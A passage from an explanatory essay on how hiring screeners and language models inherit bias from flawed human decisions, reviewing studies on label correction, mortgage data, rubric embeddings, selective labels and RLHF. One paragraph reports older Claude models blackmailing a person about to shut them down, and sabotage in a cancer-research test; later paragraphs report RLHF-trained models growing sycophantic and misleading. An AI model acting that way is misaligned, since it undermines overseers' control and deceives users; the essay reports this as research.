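The rates have to come from knowledge of the task or from a small sample with both biased and fair labels. If the system tries to learn the rates and the fair decisions together, more than one answer fits the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes the same problem for values.

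Adriaensen and colleagues tested the method on real human judgements. Other researchers had primed people to be biased against boys, then asked them to predict which of 856 students would pass an exam whose results were already known. When given the rates of bias, the method predicted the actual results better than rival corrections did, and came closer to the real difference between boys and girls. The rivals forced the predicted pass rates for boys and girls together. They looked better only when checked against the biased predictions, and most firms have only that kind of data.

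### Hiding the group from the model

The firm could also leave the decisions alone and remove the name from the files. Proxies limit how much this helps, as the St George's program showed. When Kamiran and Calders removed sex from Dutch census data, the gap between men and women in a model's predictions of who had a prestigious job fell by about half, from 34.9 to 17.9 points. In the American income data, the gap rose slightly, from 16.5 to 16.7.

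Suppose, for example, that 80% of the applicants from one district have foreign-sounding names, compared with 5% elsewhere. A screener that is given postcodes but not names will predict that the recruiter shortlists 59% of daytime applicants of quality 1 from the district and 72% of those from elsewhere. It has learned to mark down applicants from the district, including those with familiar names, although the recruiter never looked at a postcode.

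The remedy is to include the name in training. A model that sees both name and postcode can attribute the penalty to the name rather than the postcode. To keep the name from affecting applicants' scores, the firm can then score each applicant once under each kind of name and average the results, weighted by how common each kind is. If a fifth of applicants have foreign-sounding names, everyone of quality 1 gets 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.69, whatever their own name. UMass' *How to train models that do not propagate discrimination?* gives a similar hiring example. Removing race from the inputs leads a model to penalize applicants according to whether they attended a public or a private college. Averaging over race avoids this and still lets the model use the type of degree, which may matter for the job.

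### Two million mortgage applications

Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, compared these approaches on 2,067,993 American mortgage applications from 2018. Hispanic or Latino applicants made up 7.2% of the sample, and lenders had denied 9.5% of them and 6.2% of the others. Tenev changed randomly chosen approvals of Hispanic or Latino applicants to denials until their denial rate doubled to about 19%. The original decisions, which he does not claim were fair, gave him a known baseline for measuring how much of the added bias each method removes.

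He trained models on the altered decisions, with credit score, income, debts, details of the loan and property, and the state and county as inputs. He set each model's cut-off so that it denied about 7.2% of applicants overall, the same share as in the altered data.

The first model had no information about ethnicity, and the second averaged over it. The third, which Tenev introduced, made two predictions for each applicant, one as if the applicant were Hispanic or Latino and one as if not, and kept the more favourable one. Training rewarded the fourth for accuracy but applied a fairness penalty when its predictions were associated with ethnicity.

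The accuracy score in the table is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen application that was originally approved above a randomly chosen one that was originally denied. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Decisions | Hispanic or Latino applicants denied | Others denied | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.5% | 6.2% | – |
| With added bias | 19.3% | 6.2% | – |
| Ethnicity left out | 17.3% | 6.4% | 0.784 |
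| Average over ethnicity | 13.5% | 6.7% | 0.785 |
| Most favourable prediction | 13.6% | 6.7% | 0.785 |
| Fairness penalty | 10.9% | 6.9% | 0.704 |

Leaving out ethnicity removed only a small part of the added bias. The model based its decisions entirely on factors such as income and county, so an inspector who checked only whether permitted inputs explained them would have found nothing wrong. The accuracy score would not have revealed the problem either. It was almost the same as for averaging, although the model denied 28% more of the Hispanic or Latino applicants, because a penalty on a whole group hardly changes the ranking of people within it and this group is a small part of the sample.

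Averaging and taking the most favourable prediction removed more of the bias but did not return the denial rate to 9.5%, partly because of the cut-off. It requires the model to deny 7.2% of all applicants, while the original decisions denied 6.5%, so the model must turn down some people whom lenders had approved.

The fairness penalty came closest to the original denial rate, but partly by denying the wrong people. It identified the fewest of the applicants whom lenders had actually denied, and it denied the most non-Hispanic applicants whom lenders had approved. The strength of the penalty was also somewhat arbitrary, as Tenev acknowledges, because a lender would not have the original decisions to tune it against. He gives no margins of error, so the tiny differences between the other methods mean little.

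The most favourable prediction should have an advantage where an input means something different for a minority. For example, at very high levels of debt relative to income, lenders had originally denied 75% of Hispanic or Latino applicants and 80% of others. A model dominated by the majority may miss this difference, while the most favourable prediction uses the lower chance of denial for every applicant. The added bias left few cases where this advantage could appear. In 97% of cases, the better prediction for a Hispanic or Latino applicant was the one that treated them as non-Hispanic, and that prediction already has the most weight in the average.

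### Bias that works through location

Tenev then added the same number of denials in a different way, by denying everyone in the census tracts with the largest shares of Hispanic or Latino residents. This also affected some of their neighbours who were not Hispanic or Latino. The method resembles redlining, in which lenders avoid a neighbourhood because of its residents' ethnicity.

The two methods that had performed almost identically now performed differently. Using the most favourable prediction left in place two-thirds of the added denials of Hispanic or Latino applicants and nearly half of those of other applicants. Treating a Hispanic applicant in the affected areas as non-Hispanic does not help much, because lenders there had now turned down applicants of every ethnicity and the model has learned that non-Hispanic people get denied too.

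Averaging worked much better, but Tenev had changed it to cover county as well as ethnicity. Each applicant's score was now a blend of what they would have received in every county, so the few affected counties had little influence. Averaging over ethnicity alone would presumably have failed for the same reason as using the most favourable prediction. Using the most favourable prediction across all counties would not have worked either, because there are so many counties that almost every applicant would look acceptable in at least one.

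The comparison is therefore mostly evidence about how much it helps to know which input carries the bias. If a recruiter rejects everyone from a district because of who lives there, the firm has to average over postcodes, and averaging over names will achieve little. Averaging over postcodes also discards any legitimate information they carry, such as the length of the commute.

### How inputs pass on a bias

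Mortgage data consist of a few dozen facts, while résumés and letters are text. Developers often convert text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content, and train on that. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studies what happens when the decisions behind the training data are biased.

The researchers had 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as correct, then raised the men's by *b* points on average and lowered the women's by the same amount. They trained models on the altered scores and imagined admitting the top 20%.

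To measure a model's bias, they ran a correspondence experiment on it, with a male and a female version of each application. They derived a formula for the average difference in predicted score:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{altered}} = \text{gap}_{\text{original}} + 2b\,\Delta$$

The first term on the right is the gap for a model trained on the original scores, and 2*b* is the advantage given to men. *Δ* measures how strongly the inputs reveal gender. It is the average rise in the estimated probability that an applicant is a man when the wording changes from female to male. The model inherits none of the added bias if the inputs reveal nothing about gender (*Δ* = 0) and all of it if they reveal gender perfectly (*Δ* = 1). The formula assumes that the bias depends only on gender.

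For the embeddings, *Δ* was 0.91, so a model inherits 1.82 of the 2 points when *b* is 1. As *b* rose to 2.5, the share of women in the admitted class fell almost to zero. The class's average original score also fell, because weaker men displaced stronger women. With embeddings from a different supplier, *Δ* was 0.67, and the measured bias grew more slowly, as the formula predicts.

The same reasoning applies to a firm whose recruiters deduct 0.8 points from an applicant's score for a foreign-sounding name. A screening model trained on those scores deducts 0.72 points for such a name if *Δ* is 0.9, and 0.08 points if *Δ* is 0.1. The firm can estimate *Δ* without knowing how biased its recruiters were. It trains a second model to guess the applicant's group from the inputs, then changes the names and measures how much the guesses change.

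### Removing gender, or choosing what to keep

Isley and colleagues compared three ways of removing gender with one that starts from a list of what should matter.

Redaction replaces names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender with neutral ones before a model sees the text. Changing those signs then can't affect the result, so the model is certain to pass the correspondence experiment. But given the redacted text for one man and one woman, a model could still tell which was which 81.3% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the full text and 50% for guessing. A model trained on biased decisions could therefore still learn the bias from subtler clues in how people write and what they have done.

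Orthogonalization adjusts the embeddings so that none of their numbers correlates with gender. The more completely it removes these correlations, the closer women's share of admissions comes to their share of applicants. That is unfair to women if they are the stronger applicants, and Isley and colleagues warn that it might count as illegal gender balancing. In their test, orthogonalization also left a moderate bias.

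Averaging (also called marginalization) scores the male and female versions of each application and combines the results. It generally did better than redaction and orthogonalization, but it admitted substantially fewer women, and a less academically prepared class, than the fourth method. Even without any added bias, the embedding model had scored the female versions 0.64 points higher, with wide uncertainty. The admissions officers did not seem to be the cause. Among applicants who were alike on the criteria officers used, men scored 0.17 points higher than women, a difference that could be due to chance. More likely, the embeddings had missed some strengths that were more common among women, and the model was using gender to compensate. Averaging removed this compensation along with the bias.

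For the fourth method, the researchers worked with admissions staff to list 396 criteria, such as grades in particular courses, years of work in different sectors and the strength of each recommendation. A language model scored every application on each criterion, and the prediction model used those scores instead of the embeddings.

| Method | Bias when gender signs change | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|
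| Embeddings of the full text | Grows with the added bias | Almost no women at the highest level |
| Redaction | None, by design | Bias can return through subtler clues |
| Orthogonalization | Moderate | A lower-scoring class than with the criteria |
| Averaging | None, by design | Fewer women and a weaker class than with the criteria |
| 396 criteria | Close to zero | The most balanced and highest-scoring class |

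The criteria revealed little about gender, ranking a man and a woman correctly only 61.7% of the time. They predicted the altered scores less accurately than the embeddings did, but the original scores more accurately. Adding the embeddings to the criteria brought the bias back. The officers had based their scores almost entirely on things the criteria covered, so the extra information in the embeddings mainly helped the model predict the bias.

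The test favors the criteria, because the researchers built them from the officers' scoring guide and judged every method by the officers' scores. Two other checks make the result more convincing. The class chosen with the criteria had competitive earlier grades and entrance exam scores, though not always the best. The researchers also repeated the exercise with enrolled students' first-year grades, to which they added bias. Selecting with the criteria again yielded students with higher true grades than selecting with the embeddings.

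This method requires less knowledge of the bias than Tenev's, because the firm does not have to work out whether prejudice entered through names, postcodes or turns of phrase, but it must know what makes a good employee. Writing the list took repeated rounds of work with the admissions staff. When the researchers used random subsets of the features, bias stayed near zero, but the quality of the class fell as the subsets got smaller.

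### A bias inside the criteria

A list of criteria cannot protect against a bias towards something on the list, because a model trained on the list can learn exactly what the biased scores reward. Isley and colleagues showed this with scores that rewarded applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, all of which were on the list, and penalized everyone else. Most of the rewarded applicants were men. Models trained on the criteria still showed almost no bias when the signs of gender changed, and they admitted more women than models trained on embeddings. But as the reward grew, the quality of the class they admitted fell, eventually below that of the class chosen with embeddings.

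A model can also weigh qualifications wrongly without having any rule about who the applicant is. If women do more public service and officers underrate women, a model may learn to give public service too little weight. It would then treat a man and a woman with the same record alike, but women would still lose places. Similarly, if applicants with foreign-sounding names more often have foreign work experience, a screener that never sees names could learn from the recruiter's rejections to undervalue that experience. Reweighting the decisions before training might reduce this error, but only if the firm knows how heavily the recruiter penalized those applicants or which fairness rule the right decisions would satisfy.

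### Amazon's résumé tool

In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had scrapped an internal recruiting tool that was biased against women. The tool penalized résumés containing terms such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The usual explanation is that Amazon's earlier hiring decisions were biased and the tool copied them. Isley and colleagues point out that missing variables could have produced the same penalty even if the decisions had been fair.

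Suppose that 60% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants have led a large software project. Résumés rarely mention this, but recruiters learn of it at interview and rightly add one point. Men will then score 0.3 points more on average than women with the same résumés. A model trained to predict these fair scores from résumés will be more accurate if it deducts points for the word "women's". Women who have led such a project will lose points too, because fewer women than men have led one.

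The researchers' evidence for this comes from their own embedding model, not from tests of Amazon's tool. When they trained the model on unaltered scores, it favoured female versions of applications. Models that also had fuller information about applicants' academic records showed almost no such bias.

If Amazon's hiring decisions were biased, it needed to correct them or keep the model from learning the bias. If the decisions were fair but the résumés left out relevant experience, correcting the decisions would have introduced an error, and it would have been better to ask every applicant about that experience. To find out which explanation is right, a firm can add the job-relevant facts it suspects are missing and retrain the model. If the penalty for "women's" shrinks, missing facts were at least part of the cause. If the penalty stays the same, biased decisions become more likely, though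 the firm may simply not have thought of the right fact. In either case, the firm should not deploy a screener that penalizes applicants for being women.

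## Improving on the demonstrator by averaging and by learning from outcomes

A screener trained on corrected decisions still learns to copy the recruiters' judgement, minus a known fault. It might do better than the recruiters by averaging their decisions, which can cancel their mistakes, or by learning from how their hires turned out instead of from their opinions.

### A model of the judge beats the judge

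A crude copy of an expert can be more accurate than the expert. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists, who had each read the personality test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and judged how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a linear model that predicted the psychologist's ratings from a weighted sum of the 11 scores in a profile. He fitted the models without using the patients' diagnoses, yet 86% of the models agreed with the diagnoses better than the psychologists they copied. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's had 0.31.

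The improvement is small, and Goldberg's algebra shows where it comes from:

$$r_{\text{judge}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_{\text{model}} = G R_e$$

*R<sub>e</sub>* measures how well the best linear model predicts the diagnoses (0.46), and *G* measures how closely the model of the psychologist agrees with that best model (0.68). *R<sub>s</sub>* measures how closely the psychologist sticks to her own weights (0.77), and *C* measures any real insight in her departures from them (0.08). The model of the psychologist scores 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist herself loses 0.07 of that score by departing from her weights and regains about 0.05 through insight that a linear model can't express. On balance her departures make her less accurate, because many of them are random slips. For example, she may rate the same profile differently on days when she is bored or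 tired, which the model never does.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reported the same result in four other tasks, but he doubted that the models had captured much expertise. He and a colleague built 10,000 models for each task with random weights, fixing only the signs so that a better test score, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. They also tried giving every fact the same weight. The figures below are correlations with the right answer.

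| Task | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling psychosis from neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Predicting students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Predicting students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Predicting how faculty would later rate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Estimating the value of ellipses under a hidden formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

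Equal weights beat the model of the judge every time, and random weights usually did about as well or better. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them.

A linear model of the invented recruiter would drop her random slips but keep the 0.8 as its weight on a foreign-sounding name. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned that a model also preserves any misconceptions its judges share. The firm could get around this by using Dawes's equal weights. Its recruiters could list the qualifications that matter, and the screener could count them equally. The screener wouldn't use their past decisions, so the 0.8 could enter only through what they chose to list.

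### What a majority vote removes

The firm could also pool its recruiters' decisions. If nine recruiters each make the right decision 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. In Goldberg's study, the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist. A linear model of that average did slightly worse, at 0.33, since averaging had already removed most of the slips.

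A fault that everyone shares doesn't average out. If nine recruiters score each applicant and all deduct 0.8 for a foreign-sounding name, averaging their scores cuts the typical random error to a third but leaves the deduction at 0.8. If only three of them make the deduction, the average deduction falls to 0.27. Opposite prejudices can cancel, as when some recruiters favour men and others favour women, but only if they all judge the same applicants.

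Voting can make a shared fault worse. Suppose nine copies of the invented recruiter vote on daytime applicants of quality 1. One recruiter shortlists 73% of those with familiar names and 55% of those with foreign-sounding ones. A majority vote of nine shortlists 93% and 62%, so the gap grows from 18 percentage points to 31. For weaker applicants of quality 0.5 with foreign-sounding names, the chance of being shortlisted falls from 43% with one recruiter to 32% with nine, because voting averages out the random slips that had helped some of them get an interview.

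Most groups fall between fully independent and fully shared errors. If *n* judges make errors of the same typical size *σ*, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three language models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 yes-or-no questions, and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82. At a correlation of 0.78, averaging three models reduces the typical error by about 8%, compared with 42% if their errors were independent. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Still, a firm that replaced its recruiters with a panel of language models should not expect the models' mistakes to cancel out.

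### Chess models that outplay their teachers

A system that imitates many people can in effect take a majority vote among them, even if it wasn't designed to. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in written records of online chess games, without ever showing them a board or the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000 and another only from players rated up to 1300, yet both played at about 1500.

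They did so only at a low "temperature", a setting that makes a model nearly always pick the move to which it assigns the highest probability. At the ordinary setting, a model picks each move about as often as its teachers did. Zhang and colleagues proved that, if every teacher is equally likely to have supplied each example, such a model can't outperform the best of them, because its results are the average of theirs.

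Suppose that in a given position players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among six bad moves. An ordinary imitator also plays the best move 40% of the time. At a low enough temperature, it almost always plays the best move, because each bad move is less common. But if 45% of players choose the same bad move, the low-temperature model almost always plays that move instead. The invented screener's cut-off of 0.6 amplified the recruiters' prejudice in the same way.

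In the experiments, most of the benefit came from a small share of positions, probably those where one blunder decides the game. A third model, which learned from players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less variety in its data, so a vote has fewer mistakes to cancel.

A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), lists this removal of errors as one of three ways a model can outperform its sources, and limits it to uncorrelated errors. A model can also learn each subject from the people who know it, provided they mostly stick to what they know, or combine pieces of knowledge that no single source had put together. A screener could benefit from learning from experts in each field if engineers had judged the engineering applicants and accountants the accounting applicants, but this would not remove a prejudice common to both professions.

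### Beating human decisions on every chosen measure

A learner can also aim to outdo its demonstrators directly. Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023), in *Superhuman Fairness*, start from well-meaning people who make mistakes. Several common measures of fairness conflict, so somebody normally has to decide how much of one to give up for another. Memarrast and colleagues avoid that decision by trying to beat the human decisions on every measure at once. They call a system *γ*-superhuman if

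$$P\big(f(\hat{y}, y, a) \preceq f(\tilde{y}, y, a)\big) \ge \gamma$$

Here *ŷ* stands for the system's decisions, *ỹ* for a set of human decisions, *y* for the right answers and *a* for the groups people belong to. The list *f* contains the measures, for which lower is better, and ⪯ means "no worse on any of them". A system that does at least as well on every measure as 96 out of 100 sets of human decisions has a *γ* of 0.96.

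Training penalizes the system on each measure where it fails to beat the demonstrator by a margin. Suppose the recruiters misjudge 24% of applicants and their shortlisting rates for two groups differ by 10 points. The margin is 2 points on each measure. A screener that misjudges 22% of applicants incurs no penalty for errors. If its shortlisting rates for the two groups differ by 9 points, it beats the recruiters by only half the margin and incurs half a unit of penalty. Training also adjusts the margins.

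The researchers tested the method on census data on income and American data on reoffending. They used four measures: the error rate, the gap between groups in favourable decisions, and two that compare the groups' rates of correct and mistaken decisions. The system matched or beat 96% to 100% of the reference decisions on all four measures. A rival method designed to balance several kinds of fairness matched or beat 0% to 42%. Two simpler methods also reached 100% in one of the four tests, which used the reoffending data without added errors.

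However, the reference decisions came from existing fairness algorithms, not from humans, and in some tests the researchers had first randomly altered a fifth of the labels and group memberships. Such errors are much easier to outdo than a prejudice that every demonstrator shares. The definition of "superhuman" is also weaker than it sounds. The invented recruiters' shortlisting rates differ by 18 points between names, so a screener with a gap of 17 points would beat them on that measure. Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge that their system could outperform badly motivated people and still be unfair, and that it ignores any kind of fairness missing from its list. If the firm lists only the gap between men and women, the name penalty can stay at 0.8.

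The same research group has since applied the idea to robots and games in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025), which assumes that people settle for behaviour they find acceptable instead of looking for the best. A beginner landing a simulated spacecraft may be content with a slow, jerky landing that does not crash. The learner has a list of quantities to keep low, such as distance from the landing pad and speed of rotation, and tries to get each one lower than in the demonstration. If it succeeds, the demonstrator should accept the result however she weighs those quantities, provided that she always prefers less of each. The method can also learn from the good stretches of an uneven performance, which would suit a recruiter who judges well in the morning and carelessly at night.

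The guarantee is about what the demonstrator would accept, so it is only as good as the list of costs. If the firm listed "foreign-sounding names on the shortlist" as a cost because its recruiters seemed to avoid them, the learner would try to shortlist even fewer people with such names than the recruiters did.

*Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Blandin and Kash, 2024) takes the opposite approach. Blandin and Kash infer how much weight a demonstrator gives to accuracy and to each kind of fairness, then train a new system with the same weights, possibly for a different task. This makes sense if the demonstrator is known for its fairness, like the university admissions board in their example. With the invented recruiters, the method would learn and copy the little weight they give to treating names equally.

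### Predicting who gets hired

All of these methods still need right answers or a list of measures, and outcomes can supply them. For example, the British lender's examiners did worse than a rule that predicted long-run profit.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their online applications, and only 10% of interviews led to a hire. Li and colleagues trained a model on applicants from 2016 and 2017 to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. They worked out whom it would have chosen from January 2018 to April 2019, updating the model as results came in.

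A model like this favours the kinds of people whose prospects it already knows to be good. If the company has interviewed few applicants of some type, the model has little evidence about them, and by passing them over it ensures that it never gets more. The researchers therefore built a second version that explores, with the score

$$\text{score} = \hat{p} + 1.96\,B$$

where *p̂* is the predicted chance of being hired and *B* is larger for applicants unlike those in the training data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 25% and a *B* of 2 points, and another has 20% and 8 points. Their scores are about 29 and 36. The standard model picks the first applicant, while the exploring model picks the second because she might turn out to be much better than predicted.

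| Who chooses the interviewees | Interviews that lead to a hire | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Standard prediction | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring prediction | 27% | 24.3% |
| Exploring prediction without race, ethnicity or gender | Slightly lower than with them | 14% |
| Standard prediction with a quota | About 10% | Close to their 13% share of applicants |

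Both models would have roughly tripled the share of interviews that led to a hire, and both selected a larger share of women than the recruiters did. Only the exploring model selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did. The quota did badly, probably because it had to be filled from each batch of 100 applicants, however strong or weak that batch was.

Li and colleagues also trained a model to mimic the recruiters. It copied them reasonably well, ranking an applicant they had interviewed above one they had not 77% of the time. But among people who got an interview, its scores were almost unrelated to who was hired, and the slight correlation was negative. The psychologists' models had improved on their judges because the judges followed a partly valid policy inconsistently. The recruiters in this company seem to have had little valid policy for a model to learn.

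### Outcomes that nobody saw

The 32% and 27% are estimates because nobody knows how an interview would have gone for an applicant who never had one, a problem known as selective labels. Li and colleagues dealt with this problem in three ways.

They first looked only at people whom the company had interviewed. Where the standard model and the model trained to copy the recruiters disagreed, the company had hired 17% to 20% of the applicants the standard model chose and 5% to 8% of those the copy chose. This comparison could be unfair to the recruiters, who may mainly help by screening out hopeless applicants. Also, an applicant who got an interview despite an unpromising file may have had some strength that the data do not record.

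The second method, which produced the estimates in the table, uses interviewed people to represent similar people who were not interviewed. Suppose 50 theatre graduates apply, recruiters interview five, and one gets a job. Each of the five then counts as ten people, and the estimated rate for all 50 is 20%. This estimate is wrong if recruiters picked the best five using information missing from the data. The researchers thought this unlikely, since recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that the researchers did not. One exception was the name of an applicant's university, which the researchers had recorded mainly as a rank.

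The third method tests that assumption. The company assigned applicants at random to recruiters who differed in strictness. If recruiters could spot hidden quality, the stricter ones should have had better interviewees, but they did not. Among applicants who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter, those with high scores from either model were hired more often than those with low scores.

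The three methods give consistent results, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the models would have chosen people the company was more likely to hire. The evidence about exploration is weaker. The exploring model could learn only from people the recruiters had also interviewed, and the researchers saw little sign that either model was learning during those 16 months. To show the benefit, they had to simulate a steady improvement in one group's prospects, which the exploring model detected much sooner than the standard one.

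### When bias reverses

Rambachan and Roth (2020) proved in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that selective labels can also make a screener favor the group that recruiters were biased against. If recruiters hold a group to a higher bar, the members they hire are unusually good, so a model trained on employees' performance may overrate the group.

Suppose all applicants have identical files, but recruiters also see a portfolio that the firm does not keep. Portfolios are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 points, each equally common in both groups, and these points equal later performance. For simplicity, recruiters make no slips and hire everyone who scores at least 1 after any deduction for a foreign-sounding name.

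| Deduction | Portfolios hired | Share hired | Average performance of those hired | Average if rejected applicants count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 80% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 2 to 4 | 60% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 1.8 | 3 and 4 | 40% | 3.5 | 1.4 |

Applicants with foreign-sounding names and those with familiar names are equally good, with an average of 2 points, but the recruiters deduct 0.8 points from applicants with foreign-sounding names. They therefore hire weaker people with familiar names, and a model trained on employees' performance predicts 3.0 for applicants with foreign-sounding names and 2.5 for the others. The more the recruiters favour a group, the lower the model's predictions for that group relative to the other. In this example, a firm that interviewed only people with a prediction above 2.75 would reject everyone with a familiar name.

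The last two columns come from the same decisions but show opposite results. The model inherits the prejudice if the firm trains it to predict who was hired, as in the third column, or if the firm treats rejected applicants as failures. Rambachan and Roth note that developers of hiring systems commonly train on the human decision. A firm therefore can't tell which way its screener will err just by knowing that its recruiters were prejudiced.

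Reversal also requires decision makers to use information that the model lacks. If the firm kept the portfolios, the model would predict the right performance for each one, whatever the name. Reversal also depends on somebody measuring the outcome without prejudice. If the model can neither see nor infer which group people belong to, the effect can be in either direction.

Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theorem with records of searches by New York police. They left out each officer's stated reason for the stop to represent unrecorded information, and deleted some searches to simulate different degrees of bias. As the threshold for searching Black pedestrians fell, a model predicting contraband placed fewer of them in the riskier half, while a model predicting the officers' decisions to search placed more of them there.

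Reversal did not occur for Black and Hispanic applicants at the company Li and colleagues studied, where standard prediction chose fewer of them than the recruiters had. This does not contradict the theorem, because reversal requires recruiters to act on hidden information, and these recruiters apparently did not. Black and Hispanic applicants made up about a tenth of interviewees in the later period but under 5% of all hires, so a model trained on hiring would tend to rank them lower. They may have been weaker candidates on average, or the interviewers may have marked them down. Declined offers alone do not explain the gap, since a standard model trained on job offers chose even fewer of them, at under 2%.

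### Outcomes that people decide

Li and colleagues acknowledge that being hired depends on managers' discretion, as would performance ratings. They had ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in their training data. In their small sample of employees, the hiring models' predictions were either positively related or unrelated to top ratings and promotions, while the recruiter model's predictions were negatively related to them. This is mild evidence that the hiring models were finding good workers, but managers also decide top ratings and promotions.

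Two prejudices can cancel out in a firm's records. In the portfolio example, recruiters deduct 0.8 from applicants with foreign-sounding names, so those they hire perform at 3.0 on average, compared with 2.5 for everyone else. If managers then rate them 0.5 too low, both groups' recorded ratings average 2.5, and the firm might conclude that neither its recruiters nor its managers were prejudiced.

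The firm could look for an outcome that depends less on its own staff's judgment. Sales figures or error counts might work, unless managers give the best customers or the easiest work to people they like. A better check is to give a work test to a random sample of all applicants, including those the recruiters would reject, and have people who can't see the names mark it. That would give the screener some results undistorted by the recruiters' selection or the managers' ratings. The firm would still have to decide what to test, and testing polished small talk with customers could bring back the preference for people who "fit in".

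## Training language models on flawed text and ratings

A firm that builds a screener today would probably start from a language model, which can read a whole résumé and write a note on each applicant. The 0.8 can then enter the screener in more ways, because the model has learned from many people besides the firm's recruiters.

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. This is imitation learning, and everyone who wrote the text is a demonstrator. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning to train the model on example answers written by people or by other models. The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare pairs of answers. For the firm, the recruiters' old notes would be the example answers, and reviewers who compare two notes on the same applicant would supply the ratings. Correcting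 both would not remove any associations with foreign names that the model learned in pretraining.

A fault from the first stage, pretraining, can stay hidden for a long time. In one fictional test, an AI system reads company emails and finds that the man about to shut it down is having an affair. Some older Claude models, made by Anthropic, blackmailed him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the pretraining text was largely responsible. Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so in other situations the model relied on what it had learned from stories about how AI systems behave. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

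### What raters reward besides good answers

Suppose raters choose noisily rationally, with a *β* of 1, and the reward of an answer *A* is a weighted sum of its features:

$$r(A) = \sum_k w_k\,f_k(A)$$

where *f<sub>k</sub>* is how much of feature *k* an answer has and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight that raters give it. With invented weights, let being right be worth 1, agreeing with the user 0.5, and each extra 100 words 0.3. A correct answer that contradicts the user meets a wrong one that agrees and runs 200 words longer. The difference in reward is 1 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so raters pick the correct answer 48 times in 100. They would pick it 73 times in 100 if they cared only about being right. Reinforcement learning enlarges the fault, since an answer can't get any more correct than correct but can always get longer. Four hundred extra words are worth 1.2.

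In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (October 2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the flattering answers higher in quality and trusted the flattering model more, so a company that trains on such ratings will get a more flattering model.

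Agreement is not always flattery, though, because the user may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined 41,787 examples from three public collections of ratings and found that the mix of claims users made differed between them. Factual claims dominate one collection, while another has relatively more claims about morals, relationships and the users themselves. The same rate of agreement could therefore be harmless in one collection and a serious fault in another.

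Raters also notice fewer factual errors in assertive answers, as Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo showed in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, reported that ordinary training on human ratings had made a model more convincing but not more accurate. The rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming tasks. What raters assume about the model may contribute. Dandekar and colleagues, who studied ratings of a self-driving car, also ran simulations in which it was often a mistake for raters to assume that the system would go on to act perfectly. Similarly, a rater who takes a chatbot for an expert may see no need for it to express doubt.

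Some of these faults come from the learner. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, published in June 2025, Anirudh Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models on answers rewritten to exaggerate one of five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of pairs, and their preferences differed from people's in about 40%. In the training data, the five features correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36). Because the human figure is an average over five features, people may still like flattery, as Cheng and colleagues found. But raters did not prefer the features on average, so retraining them would do little to correct the models. The researchers instead added training pairs in which the plain version won, which reduced the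 disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

### Describing preferences in readable features

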